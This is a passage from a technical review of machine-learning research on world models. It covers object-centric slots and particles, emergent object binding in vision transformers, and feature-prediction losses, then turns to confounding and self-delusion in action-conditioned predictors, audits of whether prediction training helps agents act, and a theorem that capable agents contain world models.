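$H$ is the prediction error. $\tilde H$ is the average squared distance between the slots of the true next frame and those of a frame drawn at random from the data. The second term makes the loss contrastive by penalizing representations of the two frames that are too similar.

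Kipf and colleagues tested the models by running them forward without new images. A prediction succeeded if the predicted state was closer to the encoding of the true frame than the encoding of any other frame was. The table gives the percentage of predictions that succeeded.

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| No graph network | 99.9 | 97.4 | 89.7 |
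| No slots | 54.5 | 34.4 | 24.1 |
| Slots, but pixel loss | 49.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Standard autoencoder with a predictor | 98.7 | 36.1 | 6.5 |

One-step scores are not very informative here, because only one object moves, and only by one square, so even a prediction of no change would be close. Over ten steps, the choice of loss made the largest difference, followed by the slots. The graph network mattered mainly for blocked moves. Slots were nearly useless with the pixel loss, so this kind of structure does not help unless the objective uses it. Results without slots varied a lot between training runs, with a standard error of 11 points at ten steps.

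The full model did learn from prediction to put each object in its own slot, though nobody labelled the objects or gave it their coordinates. The two numbers in each slot formed a grid like the real one, apart from a rotation or reflection. The model also learned when other objects block a move.

However, the action input already indicated much of the object structure, because each push was assigned to the slot for the object it moved. If the third slot receives "right" whenever the green circle moves right, the easiest way to predict that slot is to store the circle there. A robot's motor command doesn't specify which object it will move, so the robot has to discover this.

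In the Atari games, where every slot received the same action, the slots were harder to interpret. After ten steps, five slots did better than one in Space Invaders (11.8% against 6.0%) but worse in Pong (5.3% against 11.5%). The encoder also finds objects by their appearance, so it can't assign two identical invaders to different slots. Kipf and colleagues point out that the architecture even allows every slot to hold the same information, so slots encourage separate representations but don't guarantee them.

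### Object information without slots

Vision models have become much larger since then, and some contain information about objects that their designers didn't build in. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested models that divide an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector for each one. They trained probes to decide from two of these vectors, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches belong to the same object. The most successful probe computed the score $x^\top W y+b$, with learned $W$ and $b$. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

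| Model | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Represent altered views of one image alike | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in an image | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 76.3% |

When Li and colleagues removed this information from a model's activity, the model became worse at its training task, so it was using the information. But the weakest result came from MAE, whose objective is closest to pixel prediction. All four models learned from still images without actions, and no published study appears to have tried this probe on an action-conditioned predictor.

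High accuracy in such a test can come largely from patches that are close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance $d$ between two patches of one object. The probability that it correctly grouped them roughly followed

$$P(d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

In one set of photographs, it fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. With DINO-family models, the probe correctly grouped 97.5% of the pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more.

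The probability stays above zero at long distances, but Singal found that what remains partly reflects the type of object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes. For the kitchen, this would mean that the models encode that two distant patches are both "cup" more reliably than they encode which cup each belongs to. A planner needs to distinguish the cups to move only one of them.

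A predictor also has to match each object in one frame to the same object in the next. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) tested this on real videos by comparing a method that finds objects in each frame separately with SlotContrast, which carries slots from frame to frame. On a scale where random groupings score 0 and perfect ones score 100, the two did about equally well within single frames, at 41.7 and 41.9. Across whole videos, the separate method scored 12.1 and SlotContrast 32.1. Following an object over time therefore takes more than features that are good enough for grouping pixels.

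### Poking a predictor

Models trained to predict motion provide stronger evidence for emergence. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) define an object as a group of things that move together when pushed, an idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Their model learned from internet videos to predict optical flow, the direction and distance each part of an image moves. It has no slots and was trained without labelled objects.

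Venkatesh and colleagues find objects in a still image by applying virtual pokes. They specify that one small patch moves slightly to the right, for example, and have the model predict the movement of all other patches. If the patch is on a cup's handle, the rest of the cup should move too while the counter stays still. They repeat this with pokes in different directions and group the parts whose movements are correlated. On a benchmark of 500 images, the resulting groups matched movable objects better than those from DINO or from Segment Anything, a model trained on labelled segments. Part of the advantage comes from defining objects by what moves together, since Segment Anything often separates a logo from its bottle, which is reasonable for other purposes.

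In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of test on a larger predictor that starts from raw video patches. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of video and extracted objects, depth and optical flow by having it predict what would happen under hypothetical changes. Predictors in an earlier approach output a single best guess, which blurred the image when several movements were possible. The newer models predict probabilities and can sample one sharp outcome at a time, which makes it easier to see which parts of a scene move together.

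A poke is similar to an action, and these models show that a predictor without slots can learn which parts of a scene belong together. But a poke specifies part of the result, namely how one patch will move, while a motor command specifies only what the robot does, so the model must also predict whether the hand will reach the cup at all. The test finds objects in the model's predictions, not in its internal state, so it is evidence that the model has learned about objects, but not that it represents them separately. Kotar and colleagues report that adding the extracted objects to the training data as new inputs and targets improves the predictions, so making the structure explicit appears to help even a model that already contains it implicitly.

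### Slots and particles in current models

Designers still build objects into their models, mainly for robots. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) uses slots that compete for parts of the image. At each image location, the slots' weights sum to 1, so a location assigned mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. The model first learns its slots by reconstructing frames recorded during random behaviour. A transformer then predicts the next slots from past slots and actions, and the robot learns to act by training on these predictions.

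The robot had to reach, push or pick up a target. In one group of tasks the target was red (or the reddest object), and in the other it was the odd one out, which the robot could identify only by comparing objects. The table gives average success rates. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are leading methods whose predictors use one undivided state.

| Tasks | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
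| Red target | 89.4% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% |
| Odd one out | 74.6% | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% |

Slots clearly helped when the task required comparing objects. When the target was simply red, DreamerV3 did better than the slot model at pushing (97.1% against 82.8%) and picking up (96.7% against 85.8%). The version without slots is closest in design to the slot model, but comparing the two probably exaggerates the benefit of slots, because the version without them did much worse than DreamerV3 even on easy tasks. These scores also depend on how well the robot learned to act, and the component that chooses actions was designed to take slots as input.

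The slots still depended on the training data. Random behaviour rarely lifts a block off the table, so when Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder after its initial training, lifted blocks dissolved in its reconstructions. They had to keep training the encoder while the robot learned.

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaces slots with particles. Each particle has a position, size, depth, transparency and description of its appearance, which the model learns from video. The main comparison is unusually fair because the other model has the same architecture and number of parameters, but uses fixed image patches as its units. With recorded robot actions as input, the particle model scored 27.06 on one dataset and the patch model 25.33, on a logarithmic scale of pixel accuracy, so the particle model's squared error was roughly a third lower. On another dataset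 the scores were nearly equal, at 29.5 and 29.29.

Pixel accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has preserved a small object, so a tie does not show that the two models represented the same things. On a measure closer to human judgements of similarity, the particle model had a clear lead on the first dataset but again almost none on the second. Daniel and colleagues say the model so far requires videos with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scene.

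Venkatesh and colleagues doubt that slots will work for complex real scenes, because a designer has to choose how many to use. With too few, several objects have to share a slot, and with too many, the way the scene is divided can become meaningless. Particles avoid part of this problem, since a model can have many and make the unneeded ones transparent.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

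Another response to the pixel problem is LeCun's proposal to predict learned features. V-JEPA 2, for example, first trains an encoder on video by predicting the representations of hidden parts. For robot planning, the encoder is then frozen, and a second network learns to predict the next frame's representation from the current one and the robot's action.

In feature space, the ball can account for more than 4 parts in 10,000 of the loss. If an encoder describes a frame with 20 numbers and uses two for the ball's position, the ball's share can be a tenth. But an encoder trained together with the predictor can collapse to the same representation for every image. Shrinking the representations lowers the loss even before they collapse completely. If the network shrinks them all to a tenth of their size, the same relative errors produce a hundredth of the squared error. This does not happen with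 a pixel loss because the target pixels are fixed.

The second term of Kipf and colleagues' contrastive loss prevents full collapse. If all frames have the same representation, $H$ and $\tilde H$ are both 0, so the loss is 1. If the predictions are right and other frames are far enough away, the loss is 0.

Many newer models use a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to compute the target. After each training step, the weights $\bar\theta$ of the copy move slightly towards the encoder's weights $\theta$, for example by

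$$\bar\theta\leftarrow0.996\,\bar\theta+0.004\,\theta$$

Training never adjusts this target to fit the prediction, so the copy removes the direct pressure on the target to become easier to predict. The constant solution would still have zero loss, but in practice removing that pressure is often enough to avoid it.

Neither method guarantees that the encoder represents every object. Two random frames usually differ in many ways, so they can have distinct representations even if the encoder leaves out the ball. If the ball moves unpredictably, leaving it out also lowers the prediction error. A feature loss can therefore give the ball no weight at all, whereas a pixel loss gives it some, though too little.

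Training slots to reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels can nevertheless help them capture objects. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that an earlier system, DINOSAUR, found object-like components in real images this way. However, a slot in such a system may not correspond to a single physical object.

### Relations that prediction did not assign

Once a model has objects, it could also represent relations between them, such as that the spoon is inside the cup. In *Inside-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested whether feature prediction leads a model to represent such relations separately. They supplied the objects by drawing a box around each one, so the experiment tests only relations. A frozen image network encodes the contents of each box. For every ordered pair of objects, the model also has up to 16 relation channels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 with no assigned meaning. The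 model predicts the later object encodings and channels from the earlier ones and the action.

Resani and Shi then added an inverse-dynamics loss, in which a small network infers the action from the channels before and after it. The actions were descriptions such as "dropping [something] into [something]". The loss adds a second objective but no new data, because it uses no labels for relations, only the actions that the predictor already receives.

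To score the channels, they assigned one to each of 13 relations computed from the boxes, such as near, above and inside. The score is the probability that a channel is higher for a random pair of objects that has the relation than for a random pair that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. They also predicted the result of each of 65 possible actions. A linear readout of the channels, trained on labelled relations, then picked the five actions whose predicted results best matched a desired set of relations, and they measured how often these included the correct action. Always picking the five most frequent actions would succeed 17.4% of the time.

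| Added loss | Channel score | Correct action in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None (prediction only) | 0.593 | 16.8% |
| Recover the action from the object descriptions | 0.608 | 20.9% |
| Recover the action from the channels | 0.658 | 42.5% |
| Recover the action from both | 0.670 | 38.0% |
| Recover shuffled actions from the channels | 0.539 | 18.4% |

With prediction alone, the channels were barely better than those of a relation network with random weights, which also had access to the boxes. In a simulated world of blocks, they were worse, scoring 0.522 against the random network's 0.641, and they stayed constant even when the relations changed. A constant channel is perfectly predictable, so it satisfies the prediction loss as well as a meaningful one does.

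In an earlier test on real video with five relations, a linear probe could read the relations from the model's object descriptions and channels with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, with or without the added loss. This is unsurprising, because the model receives the boxes from which the relations were computed. However, prediction had not dedicated channels to the relations, which agrees with the recoding argument.

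The choice of coordinates is only part of the problem, though. Even when a linear readout could use the prediction-only model's whole state, it put the correct action in the top five only 24.4% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the model that recovered actions from the channels. This is partly because the prediction-only model's forecasts of relations hardly depended on the action it was given.

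The added loss only partly worked, whereas channels trained directly on labelled relations scored 0.998. Relations such as "near" and "overlap" improved most, but "left of" never improved on real video, even though a probe could decode it. The loss required correct action labels for thousands of examples, and labelling only 5% of them made almost no difference to the channel score. The gain from the loss fell from 0.065 to 0.042 with frozen V-JEPA 2 features, and to 0.016 with video context instead of still frames, partly because the prediction-only channels had improved. Better features may therefore provide some of the same benefit as the added loss.

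### New combinations of familiar objects

The grid world of Kipf and colleagues is the clearest evidence that separate representations for each object (slots) help with new combinations. Five objects can occupy 25 squares in 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600 ways. The training data contained about 100,000 steps, so it covered at most 1.6% of these arrangements, and nearly every test arrangement was new. After ten steps, the full model was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% without slots.

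But only the full arrangements were new. Any two objects can occupy the grid in 600 ways, so each arrangement of a given pair occurred about 170 times in training on average. A graph network that processes objects in pairs had therefore already been trained on almost everything it needed. Keeping an object out of part of the grid during training, as Ventura and colleagues did with the letter k, would test whether the model can apply what it learned about one object to another, but Kipf and colleagues did not do this.

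Resani and Shi found that, with simulated blocks, the advantage of the inverse-dynamics loss persisted for numbers of blocks not seen in training and for taller stacks.

Networks without slots can also get better at new combinations if their training data is varied enough, as Kang and colleagues' video generators did. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training slotted and unslotted action-conditioned predictors on the same scenes, increasing the number of combinations step by step, and measuring how much variety the unslotted predictor needs to match the slotted one.

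## Whether the model learns what actions cause

A model that keeps a separate state for each object in a kitchen can still mispredict what happens when someone moves one, because its training data record what followed each action, which the action did not necessarily cause.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A man looks at the sky every morning and opens an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. A predictor receives his actions but cannot see the sky. In 100 days, he opens the umbrella on 45 wet days and 5 dry ones, so the predictor learns that an open umbrella means a 90% chance of rain. If someone instead opens the umbrella whenever a coin lands heads, it rains on only 50% of those days. Researchers on causality write the difference as

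$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{umbrella})=0.9,\qquad P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{umbrella}))=0.5$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the action without regard to its usual causes. The gap between the two numbers comes from confounding, in which a hidden factor (here the sky) influences both the recorded action and its apparent result.

More training does not help, because 90% is the best prediction for these data. A predictor that has learned the association has an average loss of 0.33 nats per day, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts the causally correct 50%. Minimising the loss therefore favours the 90% prediction, even though planning requires the 50%.

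The two probabilities agree if the recorded choice depended only on chance and on information the predictor also receives. Random actions meet this condition, so the card task and the letter scenes were free of confounding. An agent's deliberate choices also meet it if the predictor receives everything the agent used to make them. For example, a predictor that could see the sky as well as the man could would learn that the umbrella doesn't improve the forecast. Recordings of people are more likely to be confounded, because people act on sounds, touch, memories and plans that a camera doesn't capture.

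If a cook lifts the lid only when the pot is boiling, a predictor trained on the cook's actions can have one of two problems. If its inputs don't show whether the pot is boiling, the data are confounded. If they do, there is no confounding, but the data contain no examples of anyone lifting the lid of a cold pot.

### Models that leave out what the agent saw

A designer can also create confounding by leaving out of the model something the agent used to choose its actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict rewards from a series of actions without predicting the observations in between. These partial models take less computation because they don't generate images, and the game-playing system MuZero uses one.

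In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. Suppose the agent has hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. Teddies then account for 90% of its hugs, so a partial model predicts an average reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for going to the forest and hugging. An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets would get only 0.25 on average, and one that looks first and always chooses correctly would get 0.5. Staying at home is therefore best, but a planner that uses the partial model goes to the forest because the predicted 0.85 is higher than 0.6.

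Rezende and colleagues worked out the partial models that 500 randomly generated agents would learn from their own experience, and found that better agents would learn more unrealistically optimistic models. They note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

Their remedy is to record something that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. One choice is the action $z$ that the agent intended, before a random action occasionally replaced it. The model learns to predict the intention, and then the outcome $y$ from the intention and the action $a$ that the agent really took:

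$$p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_z p(z)\,p(y\mid z,a)$$

If the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, each intention has a probability of 0.5 and reveals which bear it faces. The formula gives the correct 0.25 for hugging regardless of the bear. The model can also simulate an agent that follows its intentions, which earns 0.5. The occasional random actions are essential because without them the agent would never hug after intending to run.

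In a simulated 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, a corrected model generated food in about half its rollouts, as it should, while the uncorrected model generated it too often. The correction requires access to the agent's internals, which researchers have for their own agents but not for people in videos.

A model that predicts the full next observation avoids the forest error without this remedy. Following the chain rule of probability, it first predicts which bear appears, then takes that observation as input when it predicts the result of a hug. A model that predicts learned features avoids the error only if those features include everything the agent reacted to.

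### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Confounding can build up over a sequence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. A sequence model trained on the expert's choices and their results learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model picks a box itself, it has a 50% chance of finding the prize but predicts the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence about which box holds the prize.

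In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The table gives the factor by which one play multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best rather than a given other machine.

| Result of the play | From the result alone | From the expert's choice | Combined |
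|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| No payout | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |

When the model chooses the machine, only the result is evidence. But a model that has learned from the expert's records also treats the choice as evidence, so its odds for a machine double each time it plays that machine and gets no payout. After ten such plays, it would favor that machine over each of the others by 1,024 to 1 and predict a payout on the next play with a probability close to 0.75, when the correct probability is close to 0.25.

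Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong machine. In one run it played the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. A version that did not treat its own choices as evidence was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

An action-conditioned predictor can mispredict payouts in the same way, because the history it receives includes the earlier choices, even though it does not choose the machine. Training on histories in which the model or agent made the choices itself fixes these predictions. Training the model to imitate the expert also requires the expert to indicate what they would have done at each step. The loss compares the model's predicted action with the expert's, while the history continues from the model's own action.

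A model cannot always learn what actions cause from a fixed collection of demonstrations, because a hidden factor may have influenced the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such a collection as an open problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. The model's error disappears if there was no such factor, and it is small if the observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

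### Actions missing from the data

Even without confounding, a predictor can be wrong about actions that nobody took, as in the thermostat example. No loss computed from the recorded data can correct this error, so correcting it requires an inductive bias or new data.

Expert demonstrations often provide little training signal about what actions cause, because success may require a narrow range of actions. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the action reveals about the next state when the current state is known. Suppose two actions lead to two different outcomes. If both actions are equally common, knowing the action lowers the prediction loss by 0.69 nats. If an expert chooses the same one 99% of the time, the average reduction is only 0.056 nats.

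Bateman and colleagues prove a limit on how much any model can gain from knowing the action, for a given mix of states and actions. They conclude that expert data limit how well any model, however large, can respond to commands. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which measures both the gain and the limit under the same mix of actions. A network might learn the effect of a rare action from a few examples and predict it correctly when the action becomes common. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable inductive bias could make this possible.

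Their experiments support collecting different data. In a simulated manipulation task with images as input, they added 500 episodes to 3,000 expert demonstrations. In the new episodes, the robot sought out actions with distinctive effects that were rare in the existing data. The resulting model followed commanded arm movements as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. More expert data also helped, so part of the problem with using demonstrations alone was that the model needed many more of them.

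Another way to find useful actions is to reward an agent when its predictor makes mistakes. *Learning to See through Action* tested this with simulated robot arms over 10 million steps. Visual curiosity rewarded the robot for views that its image model reconstructed badly. Predictive curiosity added a reward for movements whose results its action-conditioned predictor got wrong. The test measured the image model's error on 3,000 images of randomly posed robots.

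| Reward for exploring | Image error compared with visual curiosity |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 25.9% higher |
| Prediction error only | 3.7% lower |
| Visual curiosity and prediction error | 6.8% lower |
| Visual curiosity and adjusted prediction error | 14.5% lower |

The adjustment compares each prediction error with the usual error for that state and movement. Without it, the robot would favour large movements, which are hard to predict simply because they change so much. The results suggest that prediction errors lead a robot to more useful experience, but the test measured how well the robot reconstructs images, not whether its predictor became more accurate about the effects of actions.

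### Learning to experiment from records

A system may be able to learn about causes from other people's actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate an expert in worlds with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new pattern of causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible.

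In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In testing, D was often the best way to influence E. The network ran its own experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

This is consistent with the argument about self-delusion. The expert discovered the links through experiments that were part of the record, so its later choices did not depend on hidden knowledge. The network also had to act at test time, since observation alone was not enough. It carried over a method for finding causes rather than knowledge of any particular cause. The network was trained to predict the expert's next action, so the result is only indirect evidence about a network that predicts observations.

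Written explanations can supply information that the actions leave out. In another task, the rewarded object was unique in shape, colour and texture, so the data did not determine which of these mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape or texture later chose objects by the property their explanations had mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. Given four examples of experiments, the model could apply the strategy to a property that had never been the relevant one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. A predictor trained only on video and motor commands has no such explanations to learn from.

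### Models that ignore the action

A predictor can also have a low loss while hardly using its action input. If almost every recorded reach towards a cup ends in a successful grasp, the model can predict the grasp from the earlier frames. When someone commands the arm to miss, the model may still generate a successful grasp. Bateman and colleagues observed this kind of error in models trained on expert demonstrations.

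To measure it, one can keep the past the same, replace the action with one from another example, and see how much worse the prediction becomes. Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Relation Before Action*, used this test and also turned it into a training loss. If $d_i(U)$ is the error in predicting example $i$ when the model receives action $U$, the loss for a pair of examples is

$$\max\big(0,\;m+d_i(U_i)-d_i(U_j)\big)$$

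where $U_i$ is the example's own action, $U_j$ comes from another example, and the margin $m$ is 0.1. If the error is 0.20 with the right action and 0.22 with the wrong one, the loss is 0.08. It falls to zero once the wrong action's error reaches 0.30.

The next table shows the effect of removing this ranking loss. The prediction errors are calculated from the paper's published scores and are relative to the error of predicting no change.

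| | With ranking loss | Without ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the right action | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Error with a mismatched action | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Navigation error when planning | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Ordinary prediction error barely changed, so it would not have revealed that the model was relying less on the action. Planning also depended on more than sensitivity to the action. When Zhang and colleagues kept the ranking loss but removed training on multi-step rollouts, the mismatch test gave nearly the same result, but the navigation error rose to 1.14. The model also inferred each action from the images before and after the movement instead of using motor commands, so an action could contain information about the outcome it was supposed to predict.

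The mismatch test cannot detect confounding. A predictor that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain would pass easily, because swapping the recorded actions would make its predictions much worse. The ranking loss has the same limit, because it compares both predictions with the one outcome that occurred and never with what the other action would have caused. Relatedly, *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) argues that methods that strengthen a finished model's response to its action input do not teach the model which consequence belongs to which action. A better test takes several actions from the same state and compares each prediction with that action's actual outcome.

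### Why video quality does not reveal the problem

Suppose a test set contains 95 successful grasps and five in which the recorded command made the gripper miss. A model that always generates a successful grasp gets 95 right, and all 100 of its clips may look realistic. Scores that compare the overall statistics of generated and real videos do not match each clip to its command, so the five errors barely affect them. Metrics that compare each generated frame with the true one can detect the errors, although averaging over all the clips and pixels would dilute them. *MiraBench* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that no visual quality metric can distinguish such a model from one that follows its commands.

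The early Atari predictors had a similar problem: the version that wasn't given actions often had nearly as low a pixel error as the others. More recent models can score higher on quality while responding less to actions. In *Action Forcing* (2026), removing one training component reduced geometric distortion to 2%, but the model then followed movement commands poorly. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) found that a readout could not recover the action at all from the internal representations of the models with the highest pixel accuracy.

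*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses a more relevant measure for models meant to test robot controllers. It runs each controller in the real environment and in the model, then checks whether the success rates agree across controllers. A model that always predicts success would fail this test because it would make weak and strong controllers look equally good.

### Whether better prediction makes better agents

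Several recent methods train language-model agents to predict the next observation in the hope that they will act better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* examined where the improvement comes from. The agents were versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their tasks included household chores in a text environment, such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

One version received a reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation. A second received a reward when its prediction resembled a real observation from a different point in the data. A third received rewards by coin toss. The training was otherwise the same.

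| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched targets instead of true ones cut prediction accuracy by more than half, but lowered success on one attempt by less than three points. Training on true observations had added 26 points, and training on coin tosses added 19. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on learning how the environment works.

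Changes in the agents' behaviour may explain the improvement. Before training, 63% of their steps failed to produce an executed action, compared with 14% to 20% afterwards. They also got stuck in repeated cycles much less often and considered more alternatives. These changes can help an agent even if its predictions are no better.

The agents in the table could choose from a list of permitted actions. When they had to write the actions themselves, more accurate prediction did not make those actions easier to carry out. The agent trained on true observations solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 70.8% for the one trained on mismatched observations and 74.1% for the one trained on coin tosses.

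The audit shows that improved performance after prediction training is poor evidence of a better world model. It does not show that accurate predictions are useless, because the agents did not choose actions by searching over predicted outcomes. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing controller, for instance, scored much higher when it could use the predictor's hidden state. The audit also cites Gupta and colleagues' work on Rubik's cubes, where training to predict a cube's true state made that state easier to decode. Models with more decodable states gained more from later training on the task.

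Results from robots are also more favourable. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* compared robot controllers that learned to generate both actions and video. One version was also trained to predict the video that would follow from specified actions. On a benchmark with altered scenes, it succeeded in 59.3% of trials, compared with 53.4% for a version whose video predictions could not use actions and 52.5% for one that received only noisy actions. On a benchmark of kitchen tasks, the same training raised success from 28.3% to 36.7%. Part of the gain may come from training to complete partly specified action sequences, which the more successful version also received. A control with mismatched videos, like the one in the audit, would help to separate the two effects.

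### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem in the reverse direction, starting with an agent that already acts well. The agent can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. It observes the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

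They prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent handles 101 subgoals and achieves at least half the best possible success rate.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Its first action reveals which goal it is more likely to achieve. For example, one goal could be to have an action succeed at most three times in ten attempts, and the other to have it succeed more than three times. Repeating the choice with different numbers narrows down the probability that the action succeeds, without any need to examine the agent's internals.

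The theorem requires goals with several steps. An agent that cares only about the next step has to know only which action is better, so its choices need not reveal any probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of their environment.

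None of this establishes that prediction training is enough. The theorem proves that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictive model, however it was trained. It doesn't prove that a network trained to predict will contain a correct model, since the training data may be confounded or lack important actions. Even a network with a correct model may still act poorly, because it also needs a way to choose actions. The agents in the audit aren't a counterexample to the theorem, because they failed most tasks on the first attempt and so fell far short of the general competence it assumes.

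The model in the theorem is also much less than a structured world model. It consists of the probabilities of moving between states that the researchers have already defined, and the agent does not have to represent objects, places or relations separately. The model can leave some causal questions unanswered. If two features of the environment change together in one step, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever feature influences the other. An agent can therefore plan perfectly in that environment without knowing the direction of influence, but it may need that knowledge if the environment changes.
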